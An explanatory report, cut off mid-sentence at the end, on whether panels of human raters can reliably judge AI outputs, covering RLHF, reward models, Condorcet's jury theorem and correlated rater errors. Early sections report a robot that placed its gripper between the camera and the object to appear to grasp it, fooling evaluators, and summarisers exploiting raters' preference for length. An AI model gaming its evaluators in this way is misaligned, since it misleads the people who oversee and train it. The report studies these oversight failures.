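# Can panels of human raters reliably judge AI outputs they could not produce themselves?

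## What rating panels are asked to do

AI developers routinely ask people to judge their systems' outputs, for example by picking the better of two answers, saying whether a program works, or scoring a medical consultation. They use these judgements to train the systems and compare them with one another. In this report, a producer is the person or AI system whose output is judged, a rater is a person who judges it, and a panel is several raters whose judgements of the same output are combined into one verdict. Often the raters could not have produced the work themselves. Two ideas support asking them anyway. First, many fallible judges can outvote their individual errors, an idea that Condorcet's jury theorem formalises. Second, checking work is often easier than producing it, a difference known as the generator-verifier gap.

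Judging a simulated robot's backflips is an early and fairly pure case of rating outputs that the raters could not produce themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. One of their agents controlled Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator. Nobody could demonstrate the backflip because no human has a body like Hopper's. A backflip is also hard to define as a reward, the number a learning agent uses to work out how well it is doing. The researchers instead watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. Raters in these experiments could answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". The software counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded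 every "can't tell".

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, after 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour, or about four seconds each, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

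The authors gave the feedback themselves instead of using a panel. The task was also easy to judge, because anyone watching the clip can see whether the robot turned over. In related work, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the evaluators. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix let the evaluators see more of what the robot was doing and didn't depend on their own skill at moving a robot arm.

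### How ratings enter training and evaluation

Developers call this way of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they now use it widely on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual pipeline, which runs as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters pick the better answer, or give each one a score. Where several raters saw the same answers, the developers merge their votes, for instance by majority.
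3. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and can therefore score answers that no person has read.
4. They train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third step usually rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The reward model gives answer A a score $r_A$ and answer B a score $r_B$, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

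$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the expected chance of a win. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. That assumption suits slips of attention but not the gripper, where the same misleading view would push one rater after another towards the same wrong answer.

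The fitting does not require the preferred answer to be true. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and they may all be incorrect. The fourth step then pushes the model towards whatever the raters favoured. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early application to language, in which raters compared summaries of texts and preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written ones. The raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the models converged to the longest length allowed.

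Evaluation needs only the first two steps, followed by a count of the results. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or for a tie. Specialised studies recruit smaller panels. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations about simulated hearing cases without knowing which came from the AI. When the same rater scored both the AI's and a human's consultation for a case, the AI's scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs.

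Four raters is fairly typical, and many pipelines use fewer. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item. Training data can have even fewer raters per item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one preference dataset in which most comparisons have a single labeler rather than a panel.

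Korn and Welty's simulations suggest that reliable evaluations often need more than ten raters per item. But the simulations drew mostly on subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, and Korn and Welty tested whether a repeated comparison of two models would give the same result, not whether that result was correct. When the aim was only to match the majority vote, adding items helped more than adding raters.

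### Three questions about a verdict

A panel can be assessed on whether its raters agree with one another, whether they are right, and whether their verdict is better than the answer the producer had already given. Each of these needs its own evidence, but people who report panel results often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Agreement is the easiest to measure because it requires only the votes. Statisticians call it reliability, and they use validity to mean how well the votes match the truth. Measuring validity requires known answers, established independently of the raters being tested. Practitioners also call these answers gold labels or golden data, and Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) warns that good ones are sometimes impossible to get.

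The audiologist study is strong on the first count. Agreement on individual scores was only moderate, but all four raters scored the AI higher on every dimension, and the result held when the researchers left out any one rater. This does not show that the advice was correct, because four people who share a taste for thorough, well-organised explanations could produce the same pattern.

Even accurate raters may add little. Suppose a producer answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a rater answers 75% correctly. A user who sided with the rater whenever the two disagreed would end up with more wrong answers than if they had relied on the producer alone.

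### How anyone could know that a verdict is right

A panel can judge an AI output correctly only if the question it is asked has a correct answer. Even then, how people find out that answer varies a good deal between outputs.

A test or a formal check can sometimes settle whether an output meets its requirements. Developers can run tests on a program, and a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language. Lambert gives the simpler example of a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Developers hardly need a panel for such outputs, and many now train on automatic checks instead. These tasks are still valuable for research on raters, because researchers can check the votes against a known result. Christiano and colleagues did this on their standard tasks, where the simulator computed a true score that they hid from the learning agent. They compared human votes with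 those of an artificial rater that always followed the true score. On the robotics tasks, human feedback was typically only slightly less effective than the artificial rater's. In the video game Q*bert, agents trained on human votes never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

Other outputs, such as long informal proofs and research papers, are already right or wrong, but it takes an expert's slow reading to find out which. Companies respond by recruiting better-qualified raters. For the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models, and they justified each choice in one or two sentences. These precautions are sensible, but you can't tell from a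 vote whether the rater worked through every line or skimmed.

Panels vote on forecasts, business plans and proposed treatments before the outcomes are known. Experts may be good at judging whether the reasoning is sound, but the outcome is the decisive evidence of whether the proposal was good. Simulated patients, like those in the audiologist study, have no outcome to check.

Panels are also asked to judge matters of taste and values, where no settled fact exists. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers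 were 356 and 53 words long. It would be odd to call a preference for the shorter one a mistake. But errors in the answers contributed to 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, so taste doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

When a panel judges questions of value, its verdict can depend heavily on whose votes count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who were least consistent with themselves, and the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Without a fact to check against, one can argue that the new majority better reflects what people think, but not that it is correct.

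Coyne's analysis helps distinguish three purposes a rater's vote can serve. Raters may stand in for the system's designers and apply the designers' preferences to new cases. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have a right to decide, as representatives of the public. Majority voting makes sense as a way to find the truth when votes are evidence about a fact, but high agreement is not a sign of quality when the panel is meant to represent a divided population.

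The distinction matters for gold labels too. When OpenAI recruited labelers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it selected them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft threshold of 75%. Such a test measures how well people reproduce the researchers' judgements, which shows accuracy only as far as those judgements are correct.

Real answers combine several things to judge. A reply to a medical question contains claims that an expert could check, advice whose effect will show later, and a tone that some readers like and others do not. A rater who picks "the better answer" has to combine all three judgements into one vote. Coyne recommends judging each dimension separately, which seems the minimum needed to find out whether raters are right.

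### The basic measures on 100 outputs

The table below uses invented figures. Two raters, A and B, each approve or reject the same 100 outputs, of which 60 are known to be right and 40 wrong.

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | All outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both raters approve | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Only A approves | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Only B approves | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both raters reject | 3 | 17 | 20 |
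| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Individual accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that one rater's judgement of an item is correct. Rater A correctly approves 45 + 7 = 52 outputs and correctly rejects 5 + 17 = 22, so A's accuracy is 74%. Rater B correctly approves 50 and correctly rejects 20, so B's accuracy is 70%.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater approves. Despite an accuracy of 74%, A approves 15 + 3 = 18 of the 40 wrong outputs, or 45%. B approves 20, or 50%. In RLHF, the model learns to repeat what raters approve, including these wrong outputs.

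A rater's accuracy also depends on how often the producer is right. Someone who approved everything would be correct on 60 of these outputs, so A's 74 is an improvement. If a stronger producer got 90 of 100 outputs right and A judged at the same rates, A would approve 78 of the correct outputs (52/60 of 90) and reject, on average, 5.5 of the wrong ones (22/40 of 10). That is about 84 correct judgements, fewer than the 90 A would get by approving everything.

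Agreement needs a correction for luck, because two raters who both approve most outputs will often coincide without looking at them. A and B give the same verdict on 60 + 20 = 80 outputs. Each approves 70% of the time, so if their votes were unrelated they would both approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and agree on 58% in all. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of chance-corrected agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

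$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Every number in this calculation comes from the right-hand column of the table, so kappa would be 0.52 however the outputs in each row were split between correct and wrong.

Kappa is also easy to raise. If the researchers delete the 20 outputs on which A and B split, kappa rises to 1, although 18 of the remaining 80 joint verdicts are wrong. Dataset builders filter ratings in a similar but milder way. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA collected up to five ratings per sample and kept the three that agreed most. It also removed the work of raters it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. For the successor dataset, Wang and colleagues likewise kept the three closest votes,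 dropped samples where even those were far apart, and reported a kappa of 0.89. Such filters surely remove some careless ratings, but they may also remove the rating of the one person who noticed an error, and kappa does not distinguish between these cases.

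## When a majority vote beats one rater, and when it beats the producer

To work out how often a panel is right, one needs to know how often the individual raters are right and whether they tend to go wrong on the same items. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, solved the simplest case in 1785, with tribunals and assemblies in mind. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions behind his jury theorem:

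- There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.
- Every rater has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly.
- The raters' choices are independent, so learning that one rater got an item wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one did.
- The option with more than half of the votes wins.

If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If *p* is below one half, the majority becomes less accurate as the panel grows, and a large enough panel is almost always wrong. At exactly one half, extra raters make no difference. For an odd number of raters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

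$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* raters are right, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. With three raters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

| Raters | Majority accuracy at *p* = 0.6 | Majority accuracy at *p* = 0.4 |
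|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

Adding two raters to an odd-sized panel shows why the theorem holds. They can change the verdict only if the panel was split by one vote and both of them vote against the majority. In a panel split by one vote, the other votes cancel out and leave one deciding vote, so the verdict is right with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.6, the new raters correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the gain from one rater to three in the table. At *p* = 0.4 the two probabilities are reversed, so adding raters lowers accuracy. Later changes are smaller because large panels are seldom split by one vote.

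Raters' accuracy matters much more than their number. A majority vote of 47 raters who are each right 55% of the time is about as accurate as a vote of 11 who are each right 60% of the time, and both panels are wrong about a quarter of the time. Halving each rater's edge over a coin toss roughly quadruples the number of raters needed to reach the same panel accuracy.

The right-hand column describes a rater who is right less than half the time. This is unusual, because someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can guess and be right half the time. To do worse, a rater has to be responding to something misleading, such as the camera angle that made a robot seem to grasp an object, or a wrong answer that looks better than the right one. Adding more raters then makes the panel less accurate.

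The size of the majority matters too. When all raters have the same accuracy *p*, each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides them by the same factor. At *p* = 0.6 that factor is 1.5. A 6–5 verdict therefore has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being correct, or 60%, which is no better than a single rater's verdict. An 11–0 verdict has odds of about 86 to 1. The two verdicts look identical in a dataset that records only which answer won.

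A rater's overall accuracy can also hide a high error rate on wrong outputs. Suppose each rater approves 90% of correct outputs but also 60% of wrong ones. On a batch of 60 correct and 40 wrong outputs, such a rater makes 54 + 16 = 70 correct judgements on average, well above chance. A panel of 11 deciding by majority vote will approve nearly all of the correct outputs and about 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy is still about 70%, but the false positive rate has risen from 60% to 75%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the raters' mistakes cluster on the wrong outputs, which violates its independence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out a stricter version for such cases, in which a juror must beat a coin toss both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Raters of AI outputs would likewise have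 to beat a coin toss on wrong outputs as well as on correct ones.

Even that version requires the votes to be independent once we know whether the output is right, and raters who see the same misleading passage will not meet that condition. The calculations below assume independence, so they show the best a panel could do with raters of a given accuracy.

### Choosing between two attempts

A panel that beats a single rater may still not improve on the producer. Whether it does depends heavily on how people use its verdict.

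The easiest case for the panel is selection. Suppose a producer gets half of its answers right and makes two independent attempts at each question. Both attempts are right 25% of the time and both are wrong 25% of the time, and the panel's choice makes no difference in either case. In the other 50%, exactly one attempt is right. If *a* is the panel's accuracy on those pairs, the chosen answer is right with probability

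$$0.25 + 0.5a.$$

When choosing between two attempts, a single rater at *p* = 0.6 raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. A majority vote of eleven such raters picks the right attempt over a wrong one with probability *a* = 0.753, which raises accuracy to 62.7%. A perfect panel would reach only 75%, because sometimes both attempts are wrong. Eleven raters at *p* = 0.4 have *a* = 0.247 and lower accuracy to 37.3%, so the user would do better to flip a coin between the two attempts.

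More generally, if the producer is right with probability *q*, selection changes its accuracy by

$$q(1-q)(2a-1).$$

This is positive whenever *a* is above one half, so the panel can help even when it is much less accurate than the producer. With a producer who is right 90% of the time, the same 11 raters raise accuracy to about 94.6%. Much of this gain comes from having a second attempt. When two attempts by the same producer conflict, the producer's track record favours neither, so Condorcet's assumption of even odds holds and even a weak panel can help choose between them.

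That makes selection an attractive way to use raters, but *a* may be lower than their general accuracy because it covers only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A rater who easily spots nonsense may still struggle to choose between a fluent mistake and a clumsy correct answer. The benefit of selection is also proportional to how often exactly one attempt is right. If the producer makes the same mistake twice, the panel has no correct answer to choose.

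### Overruling a producer who is usually right

Suppose the producer gives a single answer to a yes-or-no question and is right 90% of the time. Eleven independent raters, each right 60% of the time, vote on the same question. If their majority vote replaces the producer's answer, accuracy falls from 90% to about 75%.

If the producer answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, the panel's majority wrongly overturns about 222 of the right answers and corrects about 75 of the 100 wrong ones. The majority is three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, so its verdict carries information, but there are nine times as many right answers to overturn. A panel of such raters would need at least 41 members for a simple majority to reach 90% accuracy.

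The raters' votes can still be useful if the producer's answer also counts as a vote, with more weight than theirs. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out how large the weights should be. Let *A* be the voters who answer yes and *B* the voters who answer no, and let voter *i* be right with probability $p_i$. If the true answer is yes, everyone in *A* is right and everyone in *B* is wrong. With independent votes, the probability of this pattern is the product of $p_i$ over *A* and $1-p_i$ over *B*. If the true answer is no, the roles are reversed. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

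$$\frac{P(\text{votes}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{votes}\mid\text{no})}
= \frac{\prod_{i\in A} p_i/(1-p_i)}{\prod_{i\in B} p_i/(1-p_i)}.$$

If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, yes is the better bet whenever this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the rule becomes a weighted vote. Yes wins if

$$\sum_{i\in A} w_i > \sum_{i\in B} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

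A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer. With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.405, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.197, about 5.4 times as much.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. A weighted vote that follows the two strong members when they agree, and lets the other three break the tie when they don't, is right 92.7% of the time. So the weaker members are worth including, but giving them equal votes makes the group less accurate than its best member.

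Sometimes a panel's weaker raters should have no influence. If three raters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to follow the third and ignore the others. If the first rater's accuracy rises to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. Whether a rater's vote can change the result therefore depends on the other raters too, even though the weight it should get depends only on that rater's own accuracy.

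The same rule determines when raters should overrule the producer. If the producer is right 90% of the time, its answer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, and each net dissenting vote from raters who are right 60% of the time divides those odds by 1.5. It takes six net dissents to make the answer more likely wrong than right, because six divide the odds by 11.4 and five divide them by only 7.6.

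| Net dissenting votes | Probability that the producer is right |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 7 | 35% |

A panel of 11 cannot produce a margin of exactly six, so it needs at least a 9–2 vote to overrule the producer. Over 1,000 questions, that rule would correct about 12 wrong answers and overturn about 5 right ones, raising accuracy from 90% to 90.7%, a tiny gain for 11,000 votes. A panel of five, which is as large as most researchers use, should never overrule this producer, even when its vote is unanimous.

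But five unanimous dissents reduce confidence in the answer from 90% to 54%. The answer is still more likely right than wrong, so the developer shouldn't replace it on that basis, but the vote is too informative to ignore. If the developer can send the question to an expert or run a test, a much smaller margin may justify doing so. If letting an error through is far worse than discarding a good answer, the developer should also reject some outputs that are more likely right than wrong.

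All of this requires knowing how accurate the voters are, which usually means testing them on known answers. Grofman and colleagues describe a shortcut for estimating accuracy without an answer key, which is to count how often each person agrees with the majority. If the other raters' majority is right with probability *M*, then a rater with accuracy *p* agrees with it at a rate *r*, where

$$r - 0.5 = (2M-1)(p-0.5).$$

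When the others' majority has a 75% chance of being right (*M* = 0.75), a rater who is 80% accurate agrees with it 65% of the time and a rater who is 60% accurate agrees 55% of the time, so the better rater scores higher. When *M* is 0.25, they agree 35% and 45% of the time, and the better rater looks worse. Weighting raters by their agreement with the majority is reasonable for an easy exam, but I would not trust it on work the raters can't reliably judge, because it may give the least weight to the people who notice the errors.

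### When the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A

Many ratings allow more than two answers, which can lower the accuracy each rater needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by List and Goodin for plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins. Raters don't need to be right more than half the time, as long as they choose the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose there are four possible answers, and each rater picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Three such raters, breaking ties at random, choose correctly 44.8% of the time. Three raters who are right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question choose correctly only 35.2% of the time, because their mistakes all land on the same wrong answer.

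Developers more often ask raters to compare two answers at a time, which has its own problem. Suppose three raters compare three answers. Rater 1 cares most about accuracy, rater 2 about completeness and rater 3 about clarity, and they rank the answers as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These 2–1 majorities form a cycle, although each rater's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet also studied this problem, now known as Condorcet's paradox.

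A simple majority then can't identify a best answer. In a knockout, whichever answer sits out the first round wins, so the person who draws up the schedule decides the result, perhaps without realising it. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

A reward model cannot represent the cycle either, because no three scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the developer collects all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance for each choice even though the panel split two to one on every pair. If the developer never collects comparisons of A with C, a model fitted to the other two pairs predicts an 80% chance that a rater would prefer A to C, even though two of the three raters prefer C.

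Cycles may be uncommon. Three raters can rank three answers in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or 5.6% if every combination is equally likely. If raters differ only on one scale, such as how long an answer should be, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal, an odd-sized panel cannot produce a cycle. Cycles become possible when raters weigh several qualities differently, as they generally do when rating chatbot answers.

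Cycles are also evidence about whether raters are correctly judging a matter of fact. If the answers had one correct ranking, and independent raters were right more than half the time on every pair, a large panel would almost always get every pair right and so would hardly ever produce a cycle. A clear cycle in a large panel therefore suggests that raters are misjudging at least one pair or that they want different things. The developer can't find out which by collecting more votes on the same comparisons. Having raters judge accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, as Coyne recommends, would help more.

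### When every criterion passes but most raters reject the answer

Raters can score each quality of an output separately using a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Suppose five raters assess a chatbot's reply to a medical question, and the reply is acceptable only if it meets all three criteria below.

| | Facts are correct | Advice is safe | Nothing vital is missing | All three met |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
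| Rater 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote | 4–1 | 4–1 | 4–1 | 2–3 |

Each criterion passes by four votes to one. If the developer takes a majority on each criterion and then combines the results, the reply is acceptable. If the developer instead asks each rater for an overall verdict, the reply fails by three votes to two, because only two raters think it meets all three criteria. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it arises here even though no rater is inconsistent and the votes are counted correctly.

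Someone would have to examine the objections, not just count the votes, to find out which procedure is right. The three objectors may each have found a real fault that the others missed, or each may have raised a false alarm. Whether raters can recognise a real fault once a colleague points it out depends partly on how well they can check it. Adding up the passes would hide the problem, since 12 out of 15 is 80%, which looks like a good score.

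Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, used Condorcet's theorem to compare voting on separate criteria with voting directly on the conclusion. Voting on the criteria is clearly better if the aim is to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, it is still usually better, but a direct vote is sometimes more reliable.

Suppose, for example, that five raters are each right 80% of the time on each of three criteria, and all their judgements are independent. A reply that meets all three criteria passes 84% of the time if the panel votes on each criterion separately. It passes only 52% of the time if each rater casts one overall vote, because a single mistaken objection is enough to make a rater reject it. The overall vote does better on a reply that fails exactly one criterion, wrongly accepting it 1.7% of the time, against 5.1% for voting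 by criterion.

Which procedure makes fewer errors therefore depends on the producer. If every faulty reply fails exactly one criterion, voting by criterion makes fewer errors when at least about 10% of replies are faultless. Below that, the overall vote does better because there are so few good replies for it to reject. Even with a stronger producer, a developer might prefer the overall vote if accepting a dangerous reply is much worse than rejecting a good one. But voting by criterion is more useful for correcting the model, since an overall rejection doesn't identify the fault.

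## How shared errors shrink a panel

The calculations so far assumed that raters make mistakes independently. Raters of AI outputs seldom do, because whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others. Programmers who took the same courses overlook the same kinds of bug, and a popular misconception leads people who hold it towards the same wrong answer. The whole panel reads the same text, so a fluent paragraph that hides a gap in the argument can mislead all of them. If each rater gets only ten minutes for a long proof, those who read it in order may all miss a flaw on the last page. Raters may also come to share mistakes by talking to each other or asking the same chatbot for help.

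The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes. Secret voting stops raters from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't remove common causes, because two raters who never meet can still be misled by the same passage. Discussion gives each rater more information to judge from, but it also makes their votes more alike. A rater who has found the bug can show it to the rest, but a rater who is confidently mistaken can also persuade them.

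### A trap that catches everyone

Suppose 20% of the items in a batch contain a trap that every rater falls for. On the other 80%, each rater is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Each rater's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as that of independent raters who are right 60% of the time on every item. Testing raters one at a time would therefore not distinguish the two kinds, although large panels of them perform very differently.

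| Raters | Majority accuracy, independent raters | Majority accuracy, shared trap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.675 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.80 |

Adding raters cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because the panel is wrong on every trap. With up to 13 raters, the panel with the trap is still slightly more accurate than the independent one, because its members are better on ordinary items. A developer who compared panels of one, three and five would see accuracy rise a little faster than Condorcet's formula predicts, and could not tell from those results that it will stop rising at 80%.

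The trap also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. An 11–0 verdict from the independent raters is almost certainly right. In the trap model, all 11 raters choose the correct answer on 3.4% of items and all choose the wrong one on 20%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 14% of the time. An 8–3 verdict can only come from an ordinary item, and it is right with odds of 243 to 1.

Real traps seldom mislead every rater, so this reversal is an extreme case. But Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, explain that advisers who make similar errors can all be wrong at once more often than they would be if their errors were independent. They also cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent. Anyone who treats a panel's votes this way will trust a unanimous verdict too much.

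### What survives of Condorcet's theorem

Boland (1989) published an early model of dependent votes, in which each voter adopts an opinion leader's view with some probability *f* and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The leader doesn't have to be a person. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, mentions the quality of the evidence in court as another possibility, and for a rating panel it could be the impression a well-written answer makes on a first reading.

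Suppose the leader and the raters are each right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a rater votes correctly only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which happens with probability (1 − *f*) × 0.6. A large panel will overrule the leader's mistake only if this probability is more than one half, so *f* must be below 1/6. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024) derive a more general threshold in *To Lead or to be Led*, which gives the same figure here. Below this threshold, the panel's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, but above it a large panel is right only as often as the leader, 60% of the time.

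*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that when the leader and voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two votes in this model is *f*², because the votes are linked only when both voters follow the leader. At the threshold, where only one rater in six follows the leader, the correlation is 1/36, or about 0.03, which few people would notice in a set of ratings.

Following a leader can also help. If 11 raters are each right 60% of the time on their own, their majority is right 75% of the time. If they each follow a leader on half of their votes, and the leader is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A shared influence is harmful when it misleads people more often than they would err on their own.

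Ladha (1992) worked with the average correlation between voters instead of modelling its cause. According to Kaniovski's summary, both parts of Condorcet's theorem still hold if the average correlation stays below a bound, which is lower for larger panels. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) extends the part about large panels to questions with several answers and to numerical estimates. If the average correlation becomes small as the panel grows, the result of a suitable voting rule still approaches the correct answer.

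Whether that happens depends on whom the developer recruits. If graduates of the same programme make identical mistakes and graduates of different programmes make unrelated ones, the average correlation between raters stays at 1 however many people the developer hires from one programme. It falls to 0.04 if the developer hires five people from each of 20 programmes, even though every rater then has four duplicates on the panel. Those 100 raters provide as much information as 20 independent ones, and adding programmes would increase that number without limit.

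In *Independent opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on such things as the evidence people share. Votes with common causes can become independent once those causes are held fixed. In the trap model, for instance, if one rater gets an item wrong, the item is more likely to be a trap, so the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too. If we already know whether the item is a trap, the first rater's mistake doesn't help predict the next rater's answer. But raters do worse than a coin toss on traps, so when those items are considered separately, the theorem's other condition fails.

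Their solution is to assume less about raters' competence. They assume that votes are independent given the common causes, and that raters' accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, accuracy is 60% at least as often as it is 40%, and 75% at least as often as it is 25%. Under these assumptions, enlarging an odd-sized panel still never makes it less accurate, but its accuracy need not approach 100%. It approaches the share of items on which each rater is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which each rater is right exactly half the time.

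Without the assumption about competence, a larger panel can be less accurate than a smaller one. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the items, the easy ones, and 40% of the time on the other half, the misleading ones. One rater is right 65% of the time overall, a majority of three is right 66% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 62% of the time. A very large panel gets almost all the easy items right and almost all the misleading items wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. The only reason extra raters did no such harm in the trap model is that accuracy on the traps was already zero.

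Pivato also describes a result by Dietrich and List (2004) that a group of voters relying on a small set of unreliable sources cannot be more reliable than those sources, however large the group is. If every rater checks a historical claim against the same encyclopedia, hiring more raters will reduce errors from careless reading but not errors that come from the encyclopedia.

### Counting the effective votes

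A common way to express the cost of dependence is the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent raters that would carry as much information as the actual panel. The statistician Leslie Kish used the formula for survey samples:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two raters, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make errors on the same items. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* votes divides the variance by *k* if the votes are independent, but only by *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) if they are correlated.

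If *r* is above zero, the effective number of raters cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, ten raters are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most ten. At 0.4, the limit is 2.5.

Working out *r* requires known answers. Raters A and B, whose votes on 100 outputs appear in the opening section, made 26 and 30 mistakes. With unrelated errors they would both be wrong on about 8 outputs, but in fact both were wrong on 18. The correlation is

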